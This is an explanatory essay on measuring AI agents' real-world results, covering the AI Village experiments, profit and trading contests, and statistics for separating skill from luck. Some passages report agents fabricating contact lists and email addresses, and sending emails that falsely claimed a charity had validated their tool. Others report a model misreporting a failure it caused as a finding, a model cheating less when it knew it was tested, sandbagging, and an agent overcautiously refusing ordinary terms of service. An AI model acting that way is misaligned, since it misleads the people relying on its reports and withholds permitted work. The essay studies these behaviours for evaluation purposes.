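| Goal in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | $1,984 |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people | 23 people came |
| Make the most profit from a merchandise store | 44 orders and $255 profit across four stores |
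| Run an experiment on human subjects | 39 of the 126 participants needed |
| Write a newsletter on Substack | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular one |

The review calls the project "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". The project shows what agents achieved with this audience and this much help, which may account for a large part of the results.

### Donors and customers who were already watching

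In the charity goal, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. It set up the donation campaign, posted on Twitter, answered questions from the public and sent out a press release. The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. But Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the main source of donations was people watching the project. Some might have given to these charities anyway, and others might have given to any charity a team of AI agents chose.

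AI Digest repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with much more capable models, this time for Doctors Without Borders. The models raised $510 from 17 donors. The 2025 models had raised nearly four times as much, so the amount raised is a poor measure of skill. Tekofsky mainly attributes the drop to a less excited audience. Viewers could no longer write in the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty.

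The newer agents also made poor choices. They promoted the campaign mostly to other AI agents, and Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging site for agents. Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the project, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that they put more effort into making the campaign verifiable than into reaching human donors. For weeks they believed that the sum to beat was $232, according to an AI-written summary from AI Digest. The audience, the rules and the models all changed between the two campaigns, so we can't tell from the totals how much each one mattered. In both years, a donation page that the agents set up and then ignored would have been a useful baseline.

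The merchandise contest has similar problems. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the final results from the stores' own accounts:

| Agent | Revenue | Orders | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $564 | 24 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $198 | 8 | $68 |
| o3 | $111 | 8 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $106 | 4 | $22 |

OpenAI's o3 had eight orders but operated as if it had none. One viewer bought a T-shirt in extra small, the only size the store offered, even though it didn't fit. The viewer probably bought it to support the project.

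The ranking is better evidence of skill than the total. All four stores could draw on the same viewers, so audience size doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4 sold three times as many items as its nearest rivals. It published many promotional articles, which may account for its lead, although viewers may also have had a favorite agent.

### Help from people in the chat

Until August 2025, any viewer could write in the agents' chat, so human involvement could help or hurt the agents' results. Some viewers gave useful advice, and others deliberately misled the agents. AI Digest reports that the agents fell for a hoax about surging squirrel stocks during the merchandise contest.

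The June 2025 event described in AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* depended on people at several points. The agents sent eight emails to venues and booked none. Staff eventually told them to drop the search and pick a park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco. Staff also supplied someone to stream the event. The host, Larissa Schiavo, volunteered in response to a tweet from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

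Whether the agents deserve credit for finding a host is debatable. *My pitch for the AI Village*, an essay by a researcher who helped conceive the project, argues that letting agents recruit people makes the test more realistic, since they can do so in real life. That is a good reason to allow such help, but an unknown agent might have posted the same tweet and received no reply. If so, Schiavo helped partly because the project was famous, an advantage that an agent working for an ordinary company wouldn't have.

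At the event, Claude Opus 4 tried to order cheese pizza for the guests, and a few minutes later three cheese pizzas arrived. They came from a running group nearby, which had some left over and knew nothing about the order. An evaluator who only checked whether pizza had arrived would have marked the order as a success.

Newer agents organized another event in June 2026. This time AI Digest assigned Schiavo to help from the start. She signed the rental agreement, did the shopping, checked the equipment at the venue and hosted the evening. More than 70 people said they would come and 15 did, according to AI Digest (2026). Attendance fell from 23 to 15 even though the models were better and their helper was more experienced, so attendance is a poor measure of the quality of either the models or the help.

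Staff have intervened less since closing the chat to viewers. Binksmith says they typically send one to four steering messages a week, during which the agents run for 20 hours. The agents are now much more independent, but a single message can still decide the result, as the instruction to pick a park did.

### Other agents and borrowed tools

An agent's teammates can also raise or lower its results. While planning the 2025 event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents spent more than eight hours looking for it. In a contest to finish as many online games as possible, some agents did better because they learned from the shared chat which games others were beating and switched to those. When AI Digest repeated the contest without the chat, each agent stayed with whichever game it had found first.

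In a few other trials, AI Digest gave a Village goal to one agent working alone. AI Village reports that the lone agents were typically about as effective as the whole group. If that holds more widely, teammates add little on balance, and a team's success can't be credited to any one member.

Software can also supply the skill that decides the result. In the Village's chess tournament, the only wins by checkmate came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess engine, to choose their moves. Passing on Stockfish's moves is like repeating the market price. The right baseline is Stockfish alone, and the agents' own chess added nothing to it.

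Connecting an engine to a chess website takes some programming skill, but the agents had help with the website as well. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* says that a staff member solved CAPTCHAs and gave DeepSeek-V3.2 working login credentials. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make a move by clicking in 28 consecutive sessions, then succeeded immediately when it followed a person's suggestion to send moves through the site's programming interface.

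### Three hundred emails

In late 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks. They invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. Most of the emails contained false claims.

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces how one of these claims developed. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International turned it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had at least reviewed the tool, and it told the other agents that this was "social proof". In later emails, the agents wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

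An evaluator who relied on the agents' reports would have credited them with a partnership that didn't exist. Asking Heifer would correct that mistake. But if the false claim had persuaded a second charity to adopt the tool, the agent would have caused that adoption, because it wouldn't have happened without the lie. Someone still has to read the emails to find out whether the agent got its result honestly.

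AI Digest told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. Under the 2026 rules, they need staff approval before contacting a stranger, but they may reply to anyone who writes to them first. The rule protects strangers from spam. It also makes the agents rely more on people who already follow the project, and their results now depend partly on which contacts the staff approve.

### How to isolate the agent's part

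One remedy is to give the agent an audience that has never heard of the project. The Village's attempts suggest that results would be much lower. To recruit people for their experiment, the agents emailed more than 25 professors at universities such as MIT and Stanford, and AI Digest reports that the response was close to zero.

Testing on strangers raises the question of consent. In 2025, researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI bots in a popular Reddit forum to study persuasion. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as people such as a trauma counselor and a survivor of sexual assault. Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising study avoided this problem by recruiting people who agreed to take part.

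Random assignment can work even with people who know the project. Suppose 2,000 newsletter readers agree to take part in a study. AI Digest sends a plain donation link to a random half and an agent's appeal to the other half. If the first group gives $440 and the second gives $600, the appeal raised an extra $160. The estimate will be too low if readers forward the appeal to people in the first group.

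An agent that runs a shop affects every customer, so designers would have to randomize weeks instead of people. Each Monday, a coin toss could decide whether the agent runs the shop that week or the shop uses a fixed price list. Some effects would carry over into the next week, because the agent's stock stays on the shelves and customers remember bad service. Designers could reduce this problem by using longer periods and ignoring data from the first few days after each switch.

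The Village agents planned to randomly assign participants to 18 conditions in their own experiment. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the survey and apparently left out the conditions by mistake, according to AI Digest's *Research Robots*. All 39 participants answered the questions, but the agents had no groups to compare.

Another remedy is to give a person the same goal, hours, budget and access to followers. If both benefit equally from the audience, that benefit cancels out when the evaluator compares their results. The agent's novelty may not cancel out, since some donors give because an AI is asking. To reduce this difference, the evaluator could tell both groups of donors that the appeal may come from a person or an AI. This comparison would show whether the agent does the job as well as a person. As with the superforecasters and the market price, a tie wouldn't show that either did better than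 doing nothing.

Comparing the agent with a weaker model in the same scaffold controls better for novelty, because both fundraisers are AI. If a new model raises $500 and an old one raises $450 at the same time from similar audiences, most of the new model's total probably comes from the setting and from skills the old model already had. Each model should start the comparison with an empty memory. In the Village, each model runs as a single copy that carries its notes from one goal to the next. During the merchandise contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled its notes with supposed software bugs and came to expect more of them, so its later results may partly reflect that history.

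To compare scaffolds using the same model, AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. This suggests that the Village's scaffold wasn't limiting the model much, though a scaffold built for one task might do better.

The project has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich. AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who can use them to check which results followed a message from a person. AI Digest usually divides the agents into two rooms, one for the best model from each leading developer and one for all the others. Giving both rooms the same goal would allow a comparison with weaker models. But the second room was working on a role-playing game during the 2026 fundraiser, and while the first room organized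 the June event, the agents in the second were told to surprise each other.

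## How many runs does it take to tell skill from luck?

A good comparison group removes much of the setting's influence from a result, but it can't remove luck. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested AI stock traders on replayed markets and found that two runs of the same model, with the same data and instructions, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in the 2026 market were only 8.7 points apart. Ordinary benchmarks have this problem too. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, notes that when one model is tested twice, its scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

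### Standard errors

Each model in Make Me a Million-Bench ran five businesses, so the results Andon Labs published show how much one model's profit varies. Claude Fable 5.2 lost $177, $95, $104, $503 and $134, an average of $203. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one result and the average. The squared differences between each loss and the average add up to about 116,900. Dividing that by four, one less than the number of businesses, gives about 29,225, and the square root is a standard deviation of $171.

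The standard error measures how far an average is likely to be from the one that endless runs would give. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which for Claude is 171/√5, or about $76. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

| Model | Average loss | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $95 | $43 |
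| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $171 | $76 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $73 | $33 |

GPT-6.2 Astra lost $113 less than Claude on average. Both averages are uncertain, so the standard error of the gap combines the two:

√(76.5² + 42.7²) ≈ $88.

As a rule of thumb, a gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance, and this one is 1.3. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini is $167 with a standard error of $54, or 3.1 standard errors.

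Shuffling the results leads to the same conclusion without a formula for the standard error. If it made no difference which model ran a business, the ten results from GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude would be equally likely to fall into any of the 252 possible splits into two groups of five. Of these splits, 64 (25%) give a gap of at least $113. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini, only 4 of the 252 (1.6%) give a gap of at least $167. Because there are three pairs of models to compare, a cautious analyst would triple that figure to nearly 5%. So there is fair evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra lost less than Gemini, but Claude's second place could be luck.

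### How many businesses would be enough?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. If the two models' standard deviations are s₁ and s₂ and the true gap is d, the number of businesses each model needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / d².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude,

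n = 7.84 × (95² + 171²) / 113² ≈ 24.

Testing three models would then take 72 businesses instead of 15. The agents spent about $238 per business in the first contest, so the larger contest would cost around $17,000, not counting compute.

With five businesses each, the test's power was at most 25%. A test this weak also exaggerates the differences it detects. The observed gap would have to reach at least $172 to count as significant, so if the true gap is $113, any significant result overstates it by half or more.

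The figure of 24 is a rough guess, because it is correct only if the true gap equals the observed one. If the true gap is half as large, each model needs about 94 businesses.

### Businesses that share a week

These formulas treat each business as independent evidence, which isn't quite right because all 15 launched on the Monday after Thanksgiving, when online shops compete hard for customers and advertising. Conditions that affect every model equally mostly cancel out when evaluators compare the models, but they still make it hard to know whether the same ranking would hold in March.

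Other conditions affect only one model's businesses. The model developer's servers may be slow that week, or Google may reject a style of advertisement that the model often uses. The model may also overrate one kind of product and build several businesses around it. That mistake is partly what the test should measure, but five failures with the same cause are weaker evidence than five with separate causes.

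Suppose a fifth of the variance in profit (the square of the standard deviation) comes from conditions that one model's businesses share that week. The true standard error is then 1.5 times the usual estimate. The standard error of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini rises from $54 to $81, and the gap is only 2.1 standard errors, which is weak evidence with so few businesses. Adding more businesses in the same week helps surprisingly little. Under this assumption, 24 businesses provide only as much information as

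24 / (1 + 23 × 0.2) ≈ 4.3

businesses in separate weeks. A designer who can afford 24 per model should therefore spread them over many weeks.

Evaluators of ordinary benchmarks make a similar mistake when they ask a model the same question several times and count each reply as new evidence. According to *evalci*, standard errors that account for this repetition can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem by resampling whole questions, with all their variants, when estimating the error. The equivalent for a profit contest is to resample whole weeks.

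### When one result decides the average

Claude's loss of $503 on funeral programs accounts for 77% of the variance in its results. Without that business, Claude's average loss would be $128, its standard deviation would fall from $171 to $37, and its gap with GPT-6.2 Astra would shrink from $113 to $38. The result belongs in the data because overspending on a bad idea is part of how the model ran its businesses, but a ranking that depends so much on one business is fragile.

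A business that starts with $1,000 can't lose much more than that, but its profit has no such limit, so the extreme results in a longer contest would probably be large profits. Statisticians call outcomes heavy-tailed when rare, extreme values account for much of the average.

Suppose 99 out of 100 businesses lose $200 and one makes $50,000. The average is a profit of

(50,000 − 99 × 200) / 100 = $302.

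An agent that starts five such businesses has a 4.9% chance of a hit. In the other 95% of contests, it appears to lose $200 every time, even though its strategy is profitable. It would need about 300 businesses for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

The standard error doesn't show that a rare hit may be missing, because five identical losses have a standard deviation of zero and the result looks perfectly precise. The median doesn't help either, because it would be −$200 with or without the hit. If rare hits are the point of the activity, as in venture capital, evaluators need either very many attempts or an earlier sign of promise. They can at least publish every result, as Andon Labs did, so readers can see how much depends on one business.

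### Alpha Arena

Trading contests produce results within days, and several have used real money. In Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gave each of six models $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts are bets on whether a price will rise or fall. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the models made a decision every two to three minutes, using prices and other figures but no news. They could bet up to 20 times their stake, so a 5% price move against them could wipe it out.

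The first season ran from October 18 to November 3, 2025. The returns below come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* has different figures from Nof1's founder, which put Claude's loss at 42% and Gemini ahead of Grok. The first three places and the last are the same in both reports.

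The ranking depended heavily on when the contest stopped. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) reports that around October 27, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. On October 31, DeepSeek was still leading with a gain of nearly 50%, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. Three days later, DeepSeek had lost most of that gain, and Qwen won.

Each model made thousands of decisions, but most of them were far from independent. In one example from Nof1, Claude reviewed the same bitcoin position 443 times in less than 16 hours and kept it every time, which amounts to one bet. All six models also traded the same coins during the same 17 days, so they shared much of their luck.

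Ross simulated traders who made random decisions on the same coins with similar leverage. Midway through the season, about 10% of them had done as well as the model then in the lead. By the end, Ross found no sign that any model had traded better than chance.

Nof1 itself had warned that early success might be luck, that the sample was small, and that rankings had varied between its trial runs. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) calls such contests "tournaments rather than measurement programs".

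Later in November 2025, Nof1 ran Season 1.5, in which eight models traded tokens that followed the prices of American technology stocks. There were four contests with different instructions:

- an ordinary contest
- one with strict limits on losses
- one in which the models could see their rivals' results
- one with high leverage

Each model had $10,000 per contest, for a total of $320,000 across all models and contests. After about two weeks, the combined accounts had lost roughly a third of their value, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026).

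Grok rose from fourth place to first, but this is weak evidence that it had improved, because the newer version, Grok 4.20, was trading different assets under different rules. Its best return was 34.6%, in the contest where it could see its rivals' results. Sina reports its return across all four contests as 12.1%, so it averaged about 4.6% in the other three. Qwen won the first season with 43 trades, but made 1,418 in the contest where Grok did best, compared with Grok's 158.

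Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to make it longer, add more controls, and test a model of its own.

### LiveTradeBench

Yu, Li and You (2025) ran a larger academic test, *LiveTradeBench*, with live prices but simulated trades. Over 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025, 21 models managed two portfolios. One held cash and up to 15 American stocks, and the other held bets on ten Polymarket questions.

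All 21 models made money on stocks, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%. They could not bet on prices falling, and the stock market rose during those weeks, so a profit required little skill. On Polymarket, returns ranged from −57.6% to +20.5%, and only four models made a profit. The two best stock traders, GPT-4.1 and o3, ranked 15th and 20th on Polymarket. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the models' risk-adjusted results in the two markets. They suggest that the markets require different skills, but both rankings could also be mostly noise.

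They also tested whether the models were guessing at random by applying each day's portfolio several days late. If a model's timing had no value, the delay shouldn't affect returns. On Polymarket, delays lowered returns by about two percentage points. With stocks, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03 percentage points. The Polymarket result is some evidence of useful timing, but it comes from only ten questions in one 50-day period.

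### Why a good trader may need years

Investors often judge a trader by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A trader who beats the risk-free rate by an average of 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 16%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

The longer the record, the easier it is to distinguish that average from zero. After T years, its standard error is 16%/√T. For 8% to be 1.96 standard errors above zero,

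√T = 1.96 × 16/8 = 3.92,

so T is about 15 years. As Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, explain, multiplying the ratio by the square root of the number of periods gives the usual test statistic, provided that returns in different periods are independent.

Even after 15 years, this trader has only about a 50% chance of a statistically significant record, because a skilled trader can also be unlucky. Raising that chance to 80% takes 30 years.

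| Annual Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of a significant record | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A trader would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 9 to have even a 50% chance of being distinguishable from luck in Alpha Arena's 17 days. GPT-4.1 had the highest ratio in LiveTradeBench's stock portfolio, 2.64, but 50 days of trading give a standard error of about 2.2, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to 7.0. Differences between the models are estimated somewhat more precisely, since all of them traded the same stocks on the same days.

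A significant Sharpe ratio still doesn't prove skill, because anyone who owns stocks in a rising market can earn one. Wang therefore split returns into the part explained by the market and popular investing styles and the remainder, called alpha. In 91 runs of six models, market and style accounted for a median of 78% of the return, and no run had a significant alpha. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision about a random stock from the same sector. The models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th for a trader with no skill.

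### The best of many entries

Picking out the best of many results can make luck look like skill in a trading contest, just as it can after private testing on Chatbot Arena. In Ross's simulation, one random trader had about a 10% chance of matching the leader. If six such traders compete independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 trading arenas for AI models. The median model made money in only two arenas, but every arena had at least one profitable model, so a company could truthfully announce a winner in all 11.

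The same thing would happen in a profit contest. Suppose 20 equally good models each ran five businesses, and each model's average profit had a standard error of $54, which is typical of the three models in Make Me a Million-Bench. On average, the top scorer would appear about $100 better than it really was, which is close to the $113 gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude.

Analysts can allow for this by using the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy with the expected best of N strategies that have no skill, rather than with zero. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives an example with 545 trials and 139 days of trading, where the expected best ratio is 0.26 per day, or more than 4 per year. An annual ratio of 3 would be excellent for a single strategy chosen in advance, but here it would be lower than the best ratio expected from luck alone. Dominus made a similar correction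 for the 527 entries on ForecastBench.

Such corrections work only if N includes the failed trials. A developer who tries 50 prompts and enters the best one has made 50 trials, even if the leaderboard shows one entry.

Public contests may also leave out the best traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no AI trading bot he tracked had shown a lasting advantage. ThinkAdvisor quotes his view that people with a working strategy will keep quiet about it. The contests are therefore better evidence of what ordinary agents do with standard tools than of the best anyone has achieved.

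### Getting more evidence from each contest

Making more and smaller bets helps most. An agent that picks the right side of an even bet 55% of the time needs about 780 independent bets for 80% power. That takes 15 years at one bet a week, or 78 days at ten a day. Small stakes also limit how much a single win can contribute to the total. A business is harder to divide. Running ten businesses with $100 each is a different task from running one with $1,000, and $100 may not buy enough advertising to learn anything.

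Replaying old markets is another way to get more runs, but models may have memorized what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022 without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Repeated runs on the same days also measure only the model's own randomness, not how the agent would have done in another market.

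Evaluators can learn more from the same number of runs by pairing them. They could give two models the same product, budget and launch date, then compare results within each pair. This removes much of the variation that comes from some products being easier to sell than others. If results within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude takes about 14 businesses per model instead of 24. However, the test no longer measures how well the models choose a product. Both models should also use the same scaffold, because *When Agents Trade* (2025) found in a live trading test that the agent's design affected results more than the choice of model.

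Common start dates matter for the same reason. A model shouldn't outrank another just because it traded in a better month. As Wang points out, a model released next year can't trade on the days this year's leaderboard covers, so designers should keep some older models running alongside the new ones. They should also repeat the contest from several start dates, since a single week can favor a particular strategy.

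Evaluators should announce the stopping date before a contest starts. If the contestants are equally skilled, an evaluator who checks the results ten times and stops as soon as a difference looks significant at the 5% level will wrongly declare a winner about 19% of the time. Alpha Arena announced its end date in advance, so Nof1 could not choose to stop on a day when a favorite was ahead. An arena with no end date needs fixed reporting dates or a statistical method that accounts for repeated checks.

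Finally, evaluators can publish differences with intervals in place of ranks. For Make Me a Million-Bench, the 95% intervals are:

| Comparison | Difference in average loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra lost less than Claude Fable 5.2 | $113 | −$99 to $325 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra lost less than Gemini 4 Neon | $167 | $41 to $293 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 lost less than Gemini 4 Neon | $54 | −$155 to $263 |

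A negative number means the model named first may really do worse. The intervals are wider than two standard errors each way because five businesses give only a rough estimate of the spread, and accounting for the shared week would widen them further. The first and third intervals include zero, so the contest can't show whether Claude belongs first, second or third.

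## What do success and failure show about capability?

When an agent gets an app into Apple's store, people could draw at least four conclusions:

- The agent can publish an app.
- It usually succeeds when someone asks it to.
- It is better at this than another agent.
- It could do related things, such as publishing an Android app or applying for a building permit.

### The evidence each claim needs

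A single success shows that an agent can do something, as long as the agent's own work produced the result. The pizzas at the AI Village's party wouldn't count as evidence of the agents' ability, because they came from a nearby running group.

One success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. At 95% confidence, it rules out only success rates below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 90%, an evaluator needs 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. If one attempt fails, the evaluator needs 46 attempts in total. Kapoor and colleagues' App Store run cost about $1,000, so 29 such runs would cost about $29,000.

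To show that one agent is better than another, an evaluator has to give both the same task, tools, budget and help, and run each enough times to separate skill from luck.

Claims about abilities related to the one tested are the easiest to make without evidence. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, discusses a table in which Anthropic gave a model's 87% on GPQA as its score for "graduate-level reasoning". From the same multiple-choice questions, one reader may conclude that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high school homework. Reuel recommends asking whether a test covers the relevant cases, whether its scores predict real results, whether its tasks measure something as abstract as reasoning, and whether the result holds in other settings.

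People who disagree about a result may be judging different claims. When Claude agents wrote a C compiler, enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the compiler with what a good compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues think the experiment was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, and weaker evidence that the compiler was fit for professional use.

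### The case for a few assisted runs

Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators need large samples only to estimate average performance. To find out the most an agent can do, evaluators can run it a few times with a generous budget and let people remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. What an agent can do only under these favorable conditions may soon become common, so a success gives institutions time to prepare. Apple, for example, could prepare for a large increase in apps submitted by agents.

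Kapoor and colleagues describe this as finding the upper limit of an agent's ability, but a success only shows that the limit is at least that high. The same model might do more with a better scaffold or more money. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski described MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The largest programs have about 100,000 lines, and the best systems at the time hadn't finished them after using as many as a billion tokens. Adamczewski's best guess was that they could finish with more tokens.

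A published success can also hide many failed attempts. If an agent has probability p of succeeding each time, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting this kind of figure, or the success rate for a given budget, alongside the best result. A 10% success rate is already a serious warning if the user can tolerate many failures, as a spammer submitting 20 apps can, but an agent with that rate would be useless to a business that needs one particular app by a deadline.

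They also concede several limits, which weaken some of the four claims more than others. Different groups may run what looks like the same experiment and get results that can't be compared. Often the only account comes from the people who ran the experiment. Published logs let outsiders check how the researchers interpreted a run, but don't let them repeat it. This matters a great deal for the claim that an agent usually succeeds in publishing an app, but less for the claim that it can, because anyone can look for the app in the store.

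Kapoor and colleagues also accept that these evaluations can't reliably rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents.

Human help makes it harder to say what the agent achieved. In the App Store experiment, the researchers blamed a crash on the scaffold rather than the agent, and they acknowledge that this was a judgment call. One way to decide such cases is to ask whether the help supplied any of the skill being tested. Solving a CAPTCHA for an agent doesn't show it how to publish an app, but when the AI Village's staff told agents to stop looking for venues and pick a park, they made a decision that was part of organizing the event.

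The internet also changes between runs. An agent that repeats the App Store task next year may find a guide written since the first attempt, or even a description of the experiment. Its success would then be poor evidence that models had improved. The warning to Apple would be just as valid, though, because spammers could use such an agent whether it worked out the process or looked it up.

### Early warning from a benchmark

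A benchmark can also reveal rare successes, though Kapoor and colleagues consider benchmarks poorly suited to early warning. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name, in which agents attempt real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, advertisements and web apps. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the test has 240 projects from the freelancing site Upwork, worth more than $144,000 in total, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

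Human judges compare the AI's work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. Many different designs could satisfy the same client, so the professional's version isn't quite an answer key. The test also isn't fully scored by real-world outcomes, because no client receives the AI's work.

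When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent passed six of 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

This supports the idea that rare successes can soon become common, but the six early successes came from a benchmark. Assisted runs are still useful for tasks that no agent can yet finish alone, because the index would record these only as failures.

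### Why failure is ambiguous

An agent may fail because of its surroundings. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to grow an iPhone app in a test where the system for issuing its bank cards was broken. An agent may also fail because the evaluator stopped too soon. Adamczewski had the impression that Nicholas Carlini ended the C compiler experiment largely on a gut feeling that progress had stalled, or perhaps because he had spent as much as he wanted to.

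Scores on the Remote Labor Index depend on the agent's setup as well as the model. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. The center found that this review improved results, so some earlier failures were probably due to the lack of a critic, and the rise from 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.8% for Fable 5 wasn't due to the model alone. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models, because its tokens cost more.

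An evaluation can count a project as a failure even if the model never attempted it. 新智元 reports that US export controls interrupted the evaluation of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. It had succeeded on 35 of them, a score of 16.1%. Counting the 22 projects it never attempted as failures would have lowered the score to 14.6%.

An agent may also be able to do a task but unwilling to. In Make Me a Million-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service and often asked for human help, but it might not have sold anything even if it had been willing. Andon Labs could test this by running the same businesses again and giving the model written permission to accept ordinary terms. If it then opened the accounts and made sales, its caution would have been the main obstacle. If it still sold nothing, lack of skill would be more likely, although the permission might not have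 been enough to change its behavior.

Instructions can also make an agent ask for too little help. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it could hand over CAPTCHAs without penalty, because otherwise it might have kept trying to solve them alone and performed below its ability.

Someone deciding whether to put an agent in charge of a shop may not care why it failed. But someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know whether it was unable to help or refused. Another user might get past a refusal with different instructions, or a developer might train it away, so counting refusals as inability would make the model look safer than it is.

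### When the agent knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI that found it in several generations of models. They told their own agent about the test partly because tests are getting harder to hide, since a capable model can guess from small cues and future models may have read about earlier experiments.

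Whether an agent thinks it is being tested matters more in tests of conduct than in tests of ability. An agent can't get an app approved by pretending to have the skill, but it can behave honestly for as long as it thinks someone is watching. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when it saw a notice that it was in a benchmark. An evaluator who saw only those runs would have judged the model much too favorably.

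An AI that misbehaves in an obvious simulation may not misbehave in real work. To learn how it behaves there, evaluators need to vary how much a task looks like a test, or study records of ordinary use.

Awareness of being tested can also make a failure misleading. A model could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or it could waste effort guessing what the test is for. Fable 5.2's suspicions in Vending-Bench 2 may have hurt its performance, in which case its low balance understates how well it would run a shop it believed was real.

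### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the percentage of Epoch AI's requirements for an employee's work that the output met. At 100%, Epoch AI would be comfortable automating the task.

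Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They may have met only the easier requirements, so this doesn't mean they could do 65% of the staff's work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A person who accepted the report because most of it was right would have published a false result.

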